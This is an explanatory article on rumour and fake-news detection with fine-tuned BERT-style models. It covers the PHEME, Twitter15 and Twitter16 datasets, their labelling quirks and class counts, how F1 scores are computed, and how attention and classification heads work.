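# Detecting rumours and fake news on social media with pre-trained language models: PHEME, Twitter15, Twitter16 and the COVID-19 datasets

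## What is being detected, and how success is measured

In rumour detection and fake-news detection, a program reads a social media post or a news article and labels it, for example as "rumour" or "non-rumour", or as "true" or "false". Since 2018, many researchers have built these programs on language models such as BERT, which have already learned from large amounts of ordinary text and need only some further training on labelled examples. They compare these programs on a few public datasets: PHEME, Twitter15 and Twitter16, which contain tweets, and several datasets of posts and articles about COVID-19. Accuracies of 85 to 97% are common on these datasets, but the same programs often do much worse on news events that were not in their training data.

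### What counts as a rumour

Researchers in this field mostly use "rumour" in a narrower sense than everyday speech, where it usually means something doubtful and often something false. *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues, 2017) defines a rumour as a circulating claim that is unverified when someone posts it, meaning that it lacks supporting evidence or that no authority or credible witness has confirmed it. The claim may later turn out to be true or false, or may never be resolved.

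The label "rumour" does not indicate whether a claim is false. *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) reports that journalists went through 2,402 PHEME rumours from nine news events and found 1,067 true and 638 false, with 697 still unverified. A perfect rumour detector run on these tweets would therefore flag more true claims than false ones. The label "non-rumour" covers everything else that circulates.

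Fake news is false by definition, but scholars disagree about what else it has to be. *A Survey of Fake News* (2018) gives a broad definition, which covers any false news, and a narrow one, which covers only false news that a news outlet published with intent to deceive. Intent is hard to judge from the text, and in the datasets an item usually counts as fake news if its label is "false" or "fake", whatever the intent behind it.

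Rumour detection means deciding whether a post is a rumour or a non-rumour, while rumour verification means deciding whether a rumour is true, false or unverified. Many authors call both tasks "rumour detection". Before "fake news" became a popular term, researchers who sorted news into true and false called their work "rumor detection", according to *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* (2021). Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) acknowledge the distinction in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, but use one name for both tasks for brevity. The safest way to tell which task a published system performs is to check the labels it chooses from rather than its title.

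### One tweet through the pipeline

Zubiaga and colleagues split the handling of rumours into four steps. To illustrate the input and output of each step, suppose that during a flood someone tweets, "Eastfield dam has cracked, police telling everyone on River Road to get out."

The first step is detection, in which the program marks each post in a stream as rumour or non-rumour. A post claiming that the dam has cracked should be marked "rumour" because nobody in authority has said anything about the dam yet. That label would be correct even if the dam had in fact cracked.

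The second step, tracking, gathers other posts about the same claim and drops those that only look similar. For example, it should drop a post reading "cracks in the dam road again, when will they fix it", which shares most of the claim's keywords but is about something else.

Stance classification then sorts the gathered posts by their attitude to the claim. "My sister lives there, she can see it" supports it, "Water company says the dam is fine" denies it, "Source?" queries it, and "Thinking of everyone in Eastfield" only comments. Stance may help show whether a rumour is true. Zubiaga and colleagues describe an earlier study of 14 rumours in which over 95% of tweets about the true rumours affirmed them, while 38% of tweets about the false rumours were denials and another 17% were questions. However, that study covered each rumour's whole life. In the first hours, when a warning would be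 most useful, people tend to support a rumour whether it is true or not.

Verification is the last step, and its answer can change over time. At noon, the best answer for the claim about the dam may be "unverified". If the county engineer confirms the crack at three o'clock, the answer becomes "true", but it was still correct to label the claim a rumour at noon.

Few systems run all four steps. Work with fine-tuned language models often skips tracking and stance, gives the model the text of the source post (the post that started the conversation), and asks for a rumour label or a truth label. *Evaluating BERT-based Pre-training Language Models for Detecting Misinformation* (Anggrainingsih, Hassan and Datta, 2022) takes this approach. It seems reasonable for detection, since a post's wording can show that its author is passing on something unconfirmed. It makes much less sense for verification,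 since a tweet saying that a dam has cracked would read the same whether or not it had. People find verification hard too. When one of the *All-in-one* researchers, who had no journalist's training, labelled the rumours of the five largest PHEME events, the labels matched the journalists' in only 60 to 65% of cases.

Some rumours go on for years, while others also emerge with breaking news. Old posts are good training data for a long-standing rumour because its vocabulary hardly changes. A breaking story brings names and places that no earlier post contained, so a detector has to handle them without having seen them in training.

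### Before the encoder models

The early systems relied on hand-designed features. Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete set the pattern in *Information Credibility on Twitter* (2011). They collected bursts of tweets on shared topics, picked out 747 that looked like news, and paid crowd workers to judge each topic from a sample of ten tweets. In a trial round, workers rated nearly everything "likely to be true", so the researchers removed that option. After dropping ambiguous cases, they had 306 topics that workers judged almost certainly true and 302 that workers judged likely or almost certainly false.

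The researchers then turned each topic into numbers: the share of tweets with a link, the share with a question mark, how long the users had held their accounts, how many followers they had, and how deep the chain of retweets went. A decision tree, which sorts items by a series of simple tests on such numbers, matched the workers' verdict on 86% of topics. With features of the text alone, it matched about 74%. These figures measure agreement with what workers believed after reading ten tweets, not whether the story was true.

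Hand-made features take a lot of labour, and some are missing when users keep their profiles private. In *Detecting Rumors from Microblogs with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Ma, Gao and colleagues used a neural network that learns features from the data instead. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. One rumour can draw tens of thousands of posts, too many to process singly, so they grouped the posts into time intervals and fed these to the network in order, as *Automatic Rumor Detection on Microblogs* (2018) explains. On data from two platforms, the network outperformed the detectors with hand-made features and needed less time to detect a rumour.

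BERT, released in 2018, is an encoder language model, a neural network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). It was trained on a large amount of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia, and it takes account of the words on both sides of each word. Researchers can adapt it to a new task with a modest number of labelled examples. RoBERTa, which had more training, and DistilBERT, which is smaller and faster, followed in 2019. Models of this size are still used alongside much larger ones. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026), a study of election rumours on Truth Social, combines large language models with smaller fine-tuned ones.

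### Training, testing and counting the mistakes

All of these systems learn from a labelled dataset, a list of posts with the answer that human annotators gave for each. Researchers divide the list into three parts. They train the model on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings such as how long to train, and hold back the test set until the end, when they use it to calculate the published score. Anggrainingsih and colleagues reserve 10% of each dataset for testing and divide the rest 3 to 1 between training and validation, so roughly 580 of the 5,791 tweets in their five-event PHEME data are in the test set.

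The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test posts with the right label. It hides which mistakes the model made. A confusion matrix shows them. Take an invented detector and 100 test posts, of which 34 are rumours:

| | Detector answers "rumour" | Detector answers "non-rumour" |
|---|---|---|
| 34 actual rumours | 17 | 17 |
| 66 actual non-rumours | 6 | 60 |

Accuracy is (17 + 60) / 100, or 77%. Precision for the rumour class asks how often the answer "rumour" was right: 17 of 23 times, or 73.9%. Recall asks how many of the actual rumours the detector found, which is 17 of 34, or 50%. F1 combines the two through their harmonic mean:

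F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the smaller of the two, so F1 cannot be high if either is very low. The rumour class has an F1 of 59.6%. The non-rumour class has a precision of 77.9%, a recall of 90.9% and an F1 of 83.9%. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 71.8%, and gives the small class as much weight as the large one.

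The five-event PHEME data contain 1,969 rumours and 3,822 non-rumours. (Zubiaga and colleagues count 1,972 and 3,830 for the same events, which leaves the percentages below unchanged.) A program that labels every post "non-rumour", known as the majority baseline, is right on 3,822 of 5,791 posts, an accuracy of 66.0%. Its F1 for non-rumours is 79.5%, from a precision of 66.0% and a recall of 100%. Its F1 for rumours is zero because it never identifies one, so its macro F1 is 39.8%. Any accuracy on these data therefore needs to be compared with 66%, not with the 50% expected from random guessing.

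On verification, systems have had lower accuracy than a baseline that always answers "true". Kochkina and colleagues trained a recurrent network on stance, detection and verification together and tested it on one unseen event at a time. Over the five large PHEME events, its accuracy was 0.492 against the baseline's 0.511, but its macro F1 was 0.396 against 0.226. They put more trust in macro F1, since a verifier that never recognises a false rumour is of little use.

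F1 for a single class can mislead as badly as accuracy. Anggrainingsih and colleagues list, as the previous best result on all nine PHEME events, a system with 83.36% accuracy, 83.59% precision, 99.64% recall and an F1 of 90.91%. If the four figures come from one test set and describe one class, then about 83.5% of the test posts belonged to that class, and the system gave the same answer for more than 99% of posts. A program that always gave that answer would also have had an F1 of about 91%. Neither class makes up nearly that large a share of the PHEME data, so the test set was probably not a simple random sample of it.

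### Two formulas with one name

The macro F1 formula above works out F1 for each class and then averages the scores. Some researchers instead average precision and recall separately over the classes, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. Both results are called macro F1, or just F1, so they are easy to confuse.

Opitz and Burst (2019) show in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the F1 of averages is never lower than the average of F1s. The two scores are equal when precision and recall are equal within every class. The gap grows when the model favours one class, giving that class high recall and low precision and another class the reverse. With two classes, the gap can approach 0.5. In one of their examples, a classifier labels only 200 of 10,200 items correctly. It finds all 100 items of the small class but also assigns nearly all of the large class to it. The average of F1s is 0.02,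 while the F1 of averages is 0.505.

Here are the scores of the two constant answers on the five-event PHEME data, along with those of the invented detector:

| | Accuracy | F1, rumour class | Average of F1s | F1 of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "non-rumour" | 66.0% | 0% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Always "rumour" | 34.0% | 50.7% | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| Invented detector | 77.0% | 59.6% | 71.8% | 73.1% |

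The two formulas give the same score to a detector that always gives the same answer, so the majority baseline's score does not show which one a researcher used. The invented detector, which misses half the rumours and raises few false alarms, scores 1.3 points higher with the second formula.

The way F1 is averaged over classes can change a published score by more than a percentage point. Anggrainingsih and colleagues give the standard single-class formulas for precision, recall and F1, but their results are consistent with averaging precision and recall over both classes and then taking the harmonic mean of those averages. For one RoBERTa model on the Twitter16 rumour task, they report 83.103% precision, 73.077% recall and an F1 of 77.768%. Classifying 50 of 52 rumours and 8 of 16 non-rumours correctly would produce all three figures and the reported accuracy. Averaging the F1 scores of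 the two classes would instead give 76.2%. The choice of formula probably makes almost no difference to their PHEME results, because the errors there are more evenly spread between the classes.

Mu and colleagues appear to use the first formula. In one of their tests on Chinese posts from the platform Weibo, precision is 0.691, recall 0.680 and F1 0.676. A harmonic mean always lies between its two inputs, so 0.676 can hardly be the harmonic mean of the other two, although averaging over three runs makes this slightly less certain. In any results table, an F1 below both precision and recall points to the average of F1s.

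Opitz and Burst recommend that average because the other formula gives overly high scores to strongly biased models, and they ask researchers at least to state which one they used. The two formulas can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows that both were still in use under the same name five years later, so a difference of a point or two between F1 scores from different research groups may come from the formula alone.

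## The benchmark tweets: PHEME, Twitter15 and Twitter16

PHEME, Twitter15 and Twitter16 are the most widely used collections of English tweets for detecting rumours and fake news. Each record contains a source post on Twitter (now X), its replies or retweets, and a label. Journalists who had followed the news decided which PHEME posts were rumours. For Twitter15 and Twitter16, researchers took verdicts from fact-checking websites such as Snopes and applied them to individual posts by rule, so "false" has a slightly different meaning in these two datasets than in PHEME.

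### How journalists labelled PHEME

PHEME is named after a research project funded by the European Commission. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team built it. Earlier collections started from rumours that researchers already knew about. Someone studying the 2011 riots in England could search for "London Eye fire" and find the tweets about that claim, but would miss any rumour they hadn't thought to look for. The PHEME team mostly started from news events instead. When its journalists spotted an event that seemed likely to produce rumours, the researchers began recording tweets from Twitter's live stream that contained the main hashtags and keywords. They always started a little late, but people kept retweeting the popular early tweets, so the team could still recover most of them.

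The stream was too large to read in full, so the researchers filtered tweets by number of retweets. The threshold was 100 for four of the large events and 25 for the Germanwings plane crash, where a higher threshold would have left too few tweets in German. For four smaller topics it was two. Most of PHEME therefore consists of tweets that had already spread widely, and a detector trained on it gets few examples of the obscure posts that make up most of Twitter.

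The journalists then went through the remaining tweets on a timeline, with the replies to each one available. They marked every source tweet as a rumour or a non-rumour and grouped the rumours into stories. For example, they put three differently worded tweets about a possible palace coup against Vladimir Putin into one story. They then labelled each story true, false or unverified and, where they could, picked out the tweet that had settled whether it was true.

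They did all this after the facts of each event had become clear, so they could judge each story's outcome with some confidence. But the delay may have made it harder to tell rumours from non-rumours. The definition depends on what people knew at the time of posting, and a claim that officials confirmed within the hour can look like ordinary news in retrospect.

In the *All-in-one* study, a non-expert matched the journalists' verdicts in only 60 to 65% of cases. The journalists knew how things had turned out, which probably explains much of the gap. Answering "true" for every rumour tweet in the same five events would have matched 51% of their verdicts, though this comparison is rough because the 60 to 65% may count stories, not tweets. That figure also comes from a single non-expert, so it does not show how often two journalists would have agreed with each other.

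The journalists labelled 7,507 source tweets, 2,695 as rumours belonging to 250 stories and 4,812 as non-rumours. Twitter had no function for requesting all the replies to a tweet, so the researchers wrote a script that read them from the website, including replies to replies. It collected 32,154 replies for the rumours alone.

Crowd workers, not journalists, labelled the replies in a random sample of 330 rumour conversations. They recorded whether each tweet supported the rumour, how certain its author sounded and what evidence it offered. The sample includes 297 English conversations, the same number as in the training and development data of RumourEval, a 2017 competition on stance and verification. The other PHEME conversations have no stance labels, so Kochkina and colleagues had to estimate stance with a trained model when they tested an older verification system on the full dataset.

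### Nine uneven events

Kochkina and colleagues released the nine-event version with truth labels in 2018. It contains 6,425 conversations, or threads, with 105,354 tweets between them:

| Event | Threads | Rumours | Non-rumours | True | False | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie Hebdo | 2,079 | 458 | 1,621 | 193 | 116 | 149 |
| Sydney siege | 1,221 | 522 | 699 | 382 | 86 | 54 |
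| Ferguson | 1,143 | 284 | 859 | 10 | 8 | 266 |
| Ottawa shooting | 890 | 470 | 420 | 329 | 72 | 69 |
| Germanwings crash | 469 | 238 | 231 | 94 | 111 | 33 |
| Putin missing | 238 | 126 | 112 | 0 | 9 | 117 |
| Prince in Toronto | 233 | 229 | 4 | 0 | 222 | 7 |
| Gurlitt collection | 138 | 61 | 77 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| Essien and Ebola | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 6,425 | 2,402 | 4,023 | 1,067 | 638 | 697 |

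The release has 1,082 fewer source tweets than the journalists labelled. Language probably accounts for most of the difference. Tweet counts for the two topics with the most obvious German-speaking audience fell from 1,022 to 469 for the Germanwings crash and from 386 to 138 for the Gurlitt collection. Of the original rumours, 235 were in German or French, and the release has 293 fewer rumours.

The first five events in the table are breaking news: the 2015 attack on the offices of the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris; a hostage-taking in a Sydney café; protests in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer shot Michael Brown; a shooting on Parliament Hill in Ottawa; and the Germanwings crash in the French Alps. They took place between August 2014 and March 2015, and each produced separate stories, from 19 about the Germanwings crash to 61 each about Charlie Hebdo and the Sydney siege.

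The other four topics are rumours that the team already knew about when it began collecting. One claimed that Prince would play a secret concert in Toronto (people queued, but he did not appear), and another claimed that the footballer Michael Essien had Ebola, which he denied. A third correctly claimed that a museum in Bern would accept an art collection from the son of a Nazi-era dealer. The fourth topic covers rumours that arose when Putin stayed out of public view for ten days. Since each topic concerns a single question, nearly all the rumours within it share one label.

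Charlie Hebdo accounts for almost a third of all threads in PHEME, and the Essien rumour for about one in 450. The verdicts are also spread unevenly across events. The Sydney and Ottawa events contain two thirds of the true rumours, 94% of the Ferguson rumours are unverified, and more than a third of the false rumours are about one concert.

By the table's counts, a program that knew only which event a rumour belonged to, and always gave that event's most common verdict, would be right on 1,693 of the 2,402 rumours, or 70.5%. Always answering "true" would be right on 44.4%. For rumour detection the same method gains much less, scoring 67.4% against 62.6% for always answering "non-rumour". When tweets from one event end up in both the training and the test set, a verification model can therefore gain a lot of accuracy just by recognising the event.

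### Why the counts differ

Kochkina and colleagues ran their experiments on all nine events and also on the five largest, which they considered better balanced because true and false claims circulated about each. The five events have 5,802 threads, 90% of the total, and many researchers use only these. *ISBC* (2026), a study of how to compress text into readable codes, uses their 5,802 source tweets, of which 1,972 are rumours and 3,830 are non-rumours. In *It's about Time* (2023), Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras give the same three numbers but mistakenly attribute them to nine events, which would have 6,425 threads.

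Anggrainingsih and colleagues use 5,791 posts, 11 fewer than the five-event total. They most likely lost these three rumours and eight non-rumours while preparing the data, for instance by removing duplicates or posts with no text left after cleaning.

The choice of events matters more than 11 missing posts. *Ensemble Deep Learning on Time-Series Representation of Tweets for Rumor Detection* (2020) describes a seven-event version with 6,178 threads, which leaves out the Prince and Essien topics because they contain almost no non-rumours. The number of rumours in the full nine-event set also varies slightly. In *Estimating predictive uncertainty for rumour verification models*, Kochkina and Liakata (2020) count 2,410 instead of 2,402. Because results on PHEME can come from quite different data, a comparison between two papers should start with the number of posts and events.

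### How Twitter15 and Twitter16 came about

Twitter15 and Twitter16 began as collections of events, each made up of a claim and all the tweets about it. According to *An Analytical Emotion Framework of Rumour Threads on Social Media* (2025), Liu and colleagues (2015) took the claims for the original Twitter15 collection from two rumour-tracking websites, Snopes and Emergent. For the original Twitter16 collection, Ma and colleagues (2016) gathered 778 events from Snopes, 64% of them rumours.

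*User Behaviors in Newsworthy Rumors* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2016) describes a related collection of 421 false stories from the same two websites, with an average of 906 tweets per story and a range of 11 to 11,064. Each verdict from a fact-checker therefore covered hundreds of tweets on average. The recurrent network that Ma and colleagues tested in 2016 could use such verdicts because it read all the posts about a claim and gave one answer for them.

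In *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning*, Ma, Gao and Wong (2017) changed the unit from the claim to the individual post. They wanted to know whether rumours spread through Twitter in a different pattern from other news, and no large public dataset had both the posts and the routes by which they spread. They made one out of the two event collections in four steps:

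1. They picked out source tweets that many people had retweeted or replied to, and ignored the rest on the ground that unpopular tweets have little impact.
2. For each of these they collected the retweets, through a separate service called Twrench, and the replies, through Twitter's website.
3. They replaced each event's label, which had been either rumour or non-rumour, with one of four: non-rumour, true rumour, false rumour or unverified rumour. The choice depended on the verdict in the matching article on a debunking website.
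4. They gave each source tweet the label of its event, with one exception. If a tweet denied a false rumour they labelled it "true", and if it denied a true rumour they labelled it "false".

Twitter15 has 1,490 source tweets and Twitter16 has 818, in four classes of almost equal size. Wu and Hooi (2022) explain in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* that the datasets combine tweets from several earlier collections with further news events from verified media accounts to balance the classes. Scores are easy to interpret because random guessing gets about 25%. However, the label can depend on which collection a tweet came from, which matters for the tests of leaking clues discussed later.

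The conversations are large because the project studied how rumours spread. On average, a source tweet has a tree of 223 posts in Twitter15 and 251 in Twitter16, and no tree has fewer than 55. The Twitter15 trees span 1,337 hours on average, or about eight weeks. Khoo, Chieu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions*, found that 89% of the posts in Twitter15 and 90% in Twitter16 were plain retweets, which add no new words. Without them, about 40 tweets per conversation remain, and most of those reply directly to the source tweet.

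Fine-tuning BERT on the source tweets alone ignores the propagation trees, which Ma, Gao and Wong built the datasets to study. There are only 1,490 source tweets in Twitter15 and 818 in Twitter16, which is very little text to train or test a language model on. With 10% of the posts held back for testing, the Twitter16 test set has about 82 posts, so each mistake lowers accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

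### One verdict for many posts

Wu and Hooi distinguish two ways of labelling posts. Event-level labelling gives every post about a claim the verdict on that claim, while post-level labelling has annotators judge each source post separately. Wu and Hooi classify Twitter15 and Twitter16 as event-level and PHEME as post-level. Other sources also commonly say that journalists labelled each PHEME tweet.

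PHEME has post-level labels for rumour detection and story-level labels for rumour verification. Journalists judged whether each source tweet was a rumour, but they gave the verdict of true, false or unverified to the story, and every rumour tweet in the story inherited it. *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany, 2021) describes this correctly. Journalists did not label the replies.

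All three datasets each give a verification model at most a few hundred separate claims whose truth somebody checked, however many posts they contain. The 2,695 rumour tweets that the journalists found in PHEME share 250 story verdicts, an average of nearly 11 tweets per verdict. Wu and Hooi count 298 events behind the 1,490 posts of Twitter15 and 182 behind the 818 of Twitter16, or roughly five posts per event in each. The largest event in Twitter15, the death of the actor Paul Walker, has 80 posts, all labelled "true".

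In PHEME, an "event" is a whole news topic, such as the Charlie Hebdo attack, which had 61 stories, whereas in Twitter15 and Twitter16 it is a single claim, which corresponds to a PHEME story. A test on unseen events in PHEME therefore holds out an entire topic, with all its names and places. The same test in Twitter15 holds out individual claims, some of which may concern people or places that also appear in the training data.

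The datasets also label denials differently. Suppose one tweet reads "Michael Essien has Ebola" and another "Essien says he does not have Ebola". Under the rules for Twitter15 and Twitter16, the first tweet is false and the second is true, since it denies a false rumour. PHEME labels both tweets "false" because its labels describe the rumour a tweet is about, which here proved false, rather than what the tweet asserts. A model that perfectly learned one labelling scheme would therefore mislabel every tweet that debunks a rumour under the other.

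Labels copied from an event can also be wrong when the search returns unrelated tweets. Wu and Hooi show a Twitter15 post with a genuine news photograph that is labelled "false" because it shares keywords with a false claim about another picture. They do not estimate how common such errors are.

### One dataset, several tasks

Combining the labels in different ways gives different tasks. Pelrine and colleagues split PHEME in five ways to compare their models with earlier results. The table below shows four of these, along with the other common versions. The last column gives the accuracy of always choosing the largest class.

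| Data | Task | Posts in each class | Largest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME, nine events | Rumour or non-rumour | 2,402 rumour, 4,023 non-rumour | 62.6% |
| PHEME, five events | Rumour or non-rumour | 1,972 rumour, 3,830 non-rumour | 66.0% |
| PHEME, nine events | True or false | 1,067 true, 638 false | 62.6% |
| PHEME, nine events | Three-way | 1,067 true, 638 false, 697 unverified | 44.4% |
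| PHEME, five events | Three-way | 1,008 true, 393 false, 571 unverified | 51.1% |
| PHEME, five events | Four-way | 3,830 non-rumour, 1,008 true, 393 false, 571 unverified | 66.0% |
| PHEME, sample of threads with three or more replies | Four-way | 800 non-rumour, 600 true, 400 false, 500 unverified | 34.8% |
| PHEME, sample of threads with ten or more users | Four-way | 245 non-rumour, 244 true, 241 false, 243 unverified | 25.2% |
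| Twitter15 | Four-way | 374 non-rumour, 372 true, 370 false, 374 unverified | 25.1% |
| Twitter16 | Four-way | 205 non-rumour, 205 true, 205 false, 203 unverified | 25.1% |
| Twitter15 | Rumour or non-rumour | 1,116 rumour, 374 non-rumour | 74.9% |
| Twitter16 | Rumour or non-rumour | 613 rumour, 205 non-rumour | 74.9% |
| Twitter15 | True or false | 372 true, 370 false | 50.1% |
| Twitter16 | True or false | 207 true, 205 false | 50.2% |

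Published counts of true and unverified rumours in Twitter16 differ by two posts. Ma, Gao and Wong report 205 true and 203 unverified rumours, whereas Wu and Hooi report 207 and 201. Pelrine and colleagues' true-or-false version has 412 posts, which fits Wu and Hooi's count.

An accuracy of 75% would be a strong result on the four-way version of Twitter15, but on the rumour-or-non-rumour version it is no better than always giving the same answer. Task names do not always make clear which version was used. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras call their two-class version of Twitter15 rumour detection, with 372 "rumours" and 370 "non-rumours". Those are the numbers of true and false rumours, and the researchers say they want to separate true from false information, so the task is verification. It leaves out the 748 tweets that are unverified rumours or non-rumours.

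The two class names also appear to be swapped. Their larger class, "rumour", is the same size as the class of true rumours, and one of their examples of a "rumour" is a tweet about the driver who died with Paul Walker, an event whose posts are all labelled "true" in Twitter15. The swap does not change macro F1, but it would mislead anyone who relied on the trained model's "rumour" label.

The meaning of "unverified" also varies. In the original data, it means that fact-checkers had reached no verdict. Khoo and colleagues wanted their model to judge a claim from the replies, so in the training data they also gave this label to source tweets that had no replies left after they removed the retweets. The change affected 21 posts in Twitter15 and 11 in Twitter16, including 17 false and 12 true rumours on which a website had already given a verdict.

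### What can be obtained today

PHEME is the easiest of the three to get. The nine-event version, *PHEME dataset for Rumour Detection and Veracity Classification*, is a free download from the research archive Figshare. Each event has a folder with separate subfolders for rumours and non-rumours, and each conversation has its own folder, named after the ID of the source tweet. This folder contains the source tweet, a "reactions" directory with the replies, an annotation file with the verdict, and a structure file that records who replied to whom. Because the archive contains the tweets themselves, it stays complete when users delete their posts. The annotations have an open licence, but Twitter kept its rights in the content of the tweets. *ISBC* still used this archive in November 2026.

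Other versions are in circulation, some with similar names. *PHEME rumour scheme dataset* (2016), by Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, contains only the 330 conversations with crowd-sourced labels. *Augmented dataset of rumours and non-rumours for rumour detection* covers the five large events and adds tweets about the 2013 Boston marathon bombings. Zejiang He's *Pheme, Twitter15, and Twitter16 dataset*, on IEEE DataPort, contains all three collections. Users should count the threads and events in their version before comparing scores with anyone else's.

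Ma, Gao and Wong also made Twitter15 and Twitter16 public, but without the text of the replies. Their files contain the text and label of each source tweet, and trees that list the IDs of the users and tweets involved with the time of each post. Researchers who want the reply text have to request the tweets from the platform by ID or get them from someone who did so earlier. Most work with BERT needs only the source tweets and can use the files as they are.

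Requests for tweets by ID return fewer results each year, because users delete posts and the platform suspends accounts. This is probably why the number of conversations shrinks from paper to paper. Khoo and colleagues used 1,413 conversations from Twitter15 and 756 from Twitter16, while Kochkina and Liakata used 1,374 and 735.

Some of the four classes have lost more tweets than others. Kochkina and Liakata's copies of the two datasets each have 3% fewer non-rumours than the originals. False rumours are down 9% in Twitter15 and 16% in Twitter16, and unverified rumours are down 13% and 14% respectively. Khoo and colleagues kept 371 of the 374 non-rumours in Twitter15 and all 205 in Twitter16. Tweets with doubtful claims seem to disappear sooner than ordinary news, so a fresh download would have fewer of the posts detectors are meant to find, and results on it would not be comparable with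 older ones.

Access to the platform has also become harder. In 2021, Pelrine and colleagues hoped that Twitter's new Academic API, which gave researchers more access to old tweets, would make it possible to repair Twitter16 by adding true tweets from the same dates as the false ones. Twitter closed the academic programme in 2023, the year it became X. Large-scale access now costs money, and even paid access does not include deleted tweets.

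## Fine-tuning BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT to label a post

A fine-tuned detector consists of an encoder and a classification head, a small network that turns the encoder's vector for a post into a probability for each label. Fine-tuning uses labelled posts to adjust the numbers in both parts, called weights or parameters. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million weights, while a training set taken from Twitter16 may have fewer than 300 posts. Nearly all of the detector's ability to process English therefore comes from the encoder's earlier training on billions of words.

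### Preparing the text

Suppose the invented tweet about the Eastfield dam also had a newspaper's user name at the start and a link at the end. Researchers often begin by replacing user names and links with placeholders. Mu and colleagues, in *It's about Time*, do this and also convert tweets to lower case, which would give "@USER eastfield dam has cracked, police telling everyone on river road to get out. URL". A shortened link is a random string that means nothing to a language model. User names can mislead the model, because it may learn that posts mentioning a certain account are rumours, which might be true only in that dataset.

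Correcting the spelling of tweets before fine-tuning doesn't seem to help. In *BERTweet*, Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2020) used dictionaries to replace slang and misspellings with standard words, and the several models they fine-tuned generally scored a little lower on the corrected tweets than on the originals.

A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, made up of common words and fragments of rarer ones. "Dam" and "police" probably have their own entries, while "eastfield" probably becomes "east" and "field". This lets the model process place names absent from its training data, although the fragments carry no information about the place. BERT also adds a token called CLS (for "classification") at the start and a separator at the end. BERT accepts up to 512 tokens, and tweets are much shorter, averaging 25 tokens in the collection that Nguyen and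 colleagues used.

BERT looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token in a table. It adds a second vector for the token's position and a third for the text segment the token belongs to, which matters only when the input is a pair of texts. Without the position vectors, the model could not distinguish "man shot police" from "police shot man".

### The attention layers

BERT's encoder is a stack of layers from the transformer, a network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. In each layer, every token's vector takes in information from the vectors of the other tokens. The layer multiplies each vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, and then computes:

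Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key, which is 64 in the smaller BERT. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Suppose the layer is updating the vector for "cracked" and only two other tokens matter. The query for "cracked" has a dot product of 16 with the key for "dam" and 8 with the key for "road". Dividing by √64 gives 2 and 1, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The result is 0.73 times the value of "dam" plus 0.27 times the value of "road". "Cracked" therefore gets a different vector here than in "he cracked a joke". Without the division, the weights would be 0.9997 and 0.0003. Vaswani and colleagues suspect that such extreme weights slow learning, because small changes in the dot products barely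 affect the output.

The smaller BERT runs 12 of these operations, called attention heads, side by side in each layer and combines their results. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

BERT replaces the maximum with a smoother function. After each of the two steps, the layer adds the step's input to the step's output and rescales the sum. The twelfth layer outputs a vector of 768 numbers for each token.

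A large attention weight on a word does not prove that removing the word would change the label, so attention weights may not explain the model's answer. Shahriar, Mukherjee and Gnawali (2021), in *A Domain-Independent Holistic Approach to Deception Detection*, fine-tuned BERT on spam, fake news and PHEME, and plotted the last layer's weights for one spam message about bank accounts. The words had nearly equal weights when averaged over all the heads, but individual heads concentrated on a few words, one of them on "you" and "bank". One message is too little to show what the model relies on.

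### From vectors to a label

The encoder produces one vector per token, but the classification head needs one for the whole post. The step that reduces them to one is called pooling. Some researchers keep only the vector of the CLS token, which has taken in information from every word through attention. Others average the vectors of all the tokens:

c = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) warn in *BERT* that the CLS vector does not represent a sentence well before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can fix this because the updates to the encoder pass through that vector. Pelrine and colleagues use the CLS vector for BERT and RoBERTa, whereas Anggrainingsih and colleagues use the mean of the token vectors. Neither team compares the two on the same model, so their results do not show which is better for detecting rumours.

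The simplest head is a single layer that computes one score per label:

z = Wc + b

With two labels and a vector of 768 numbers, W has only 1,536 weights. Suppose the dam tweet gets a score of 1.2 for "rumour" and −0.4 for "non-rumour". Softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(rumour) = exp(1.2) / (exp(1.2) + exp(−0.4)) = 3.32 / (3.32 + 0.67) = 0.83

The probability of "non-rumour" is 0.17. Only the gap between the scores matters, so 5.2 and 3.6 would give the same result.

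During training, the cross-entropy loss measures how far these probabilities are from the human label:

L = −ln p(true label)

If the journalists labelled the tweet a rumour, the loss is −ln 0.83, or 0.18. If they labelled it a non-rumour, the loss is −ln 0.17, or 1.78. A model that gave the correct label a probability of 0.01 would have a loss of 4.61, so the loss is largest when the model is confident and wrong.

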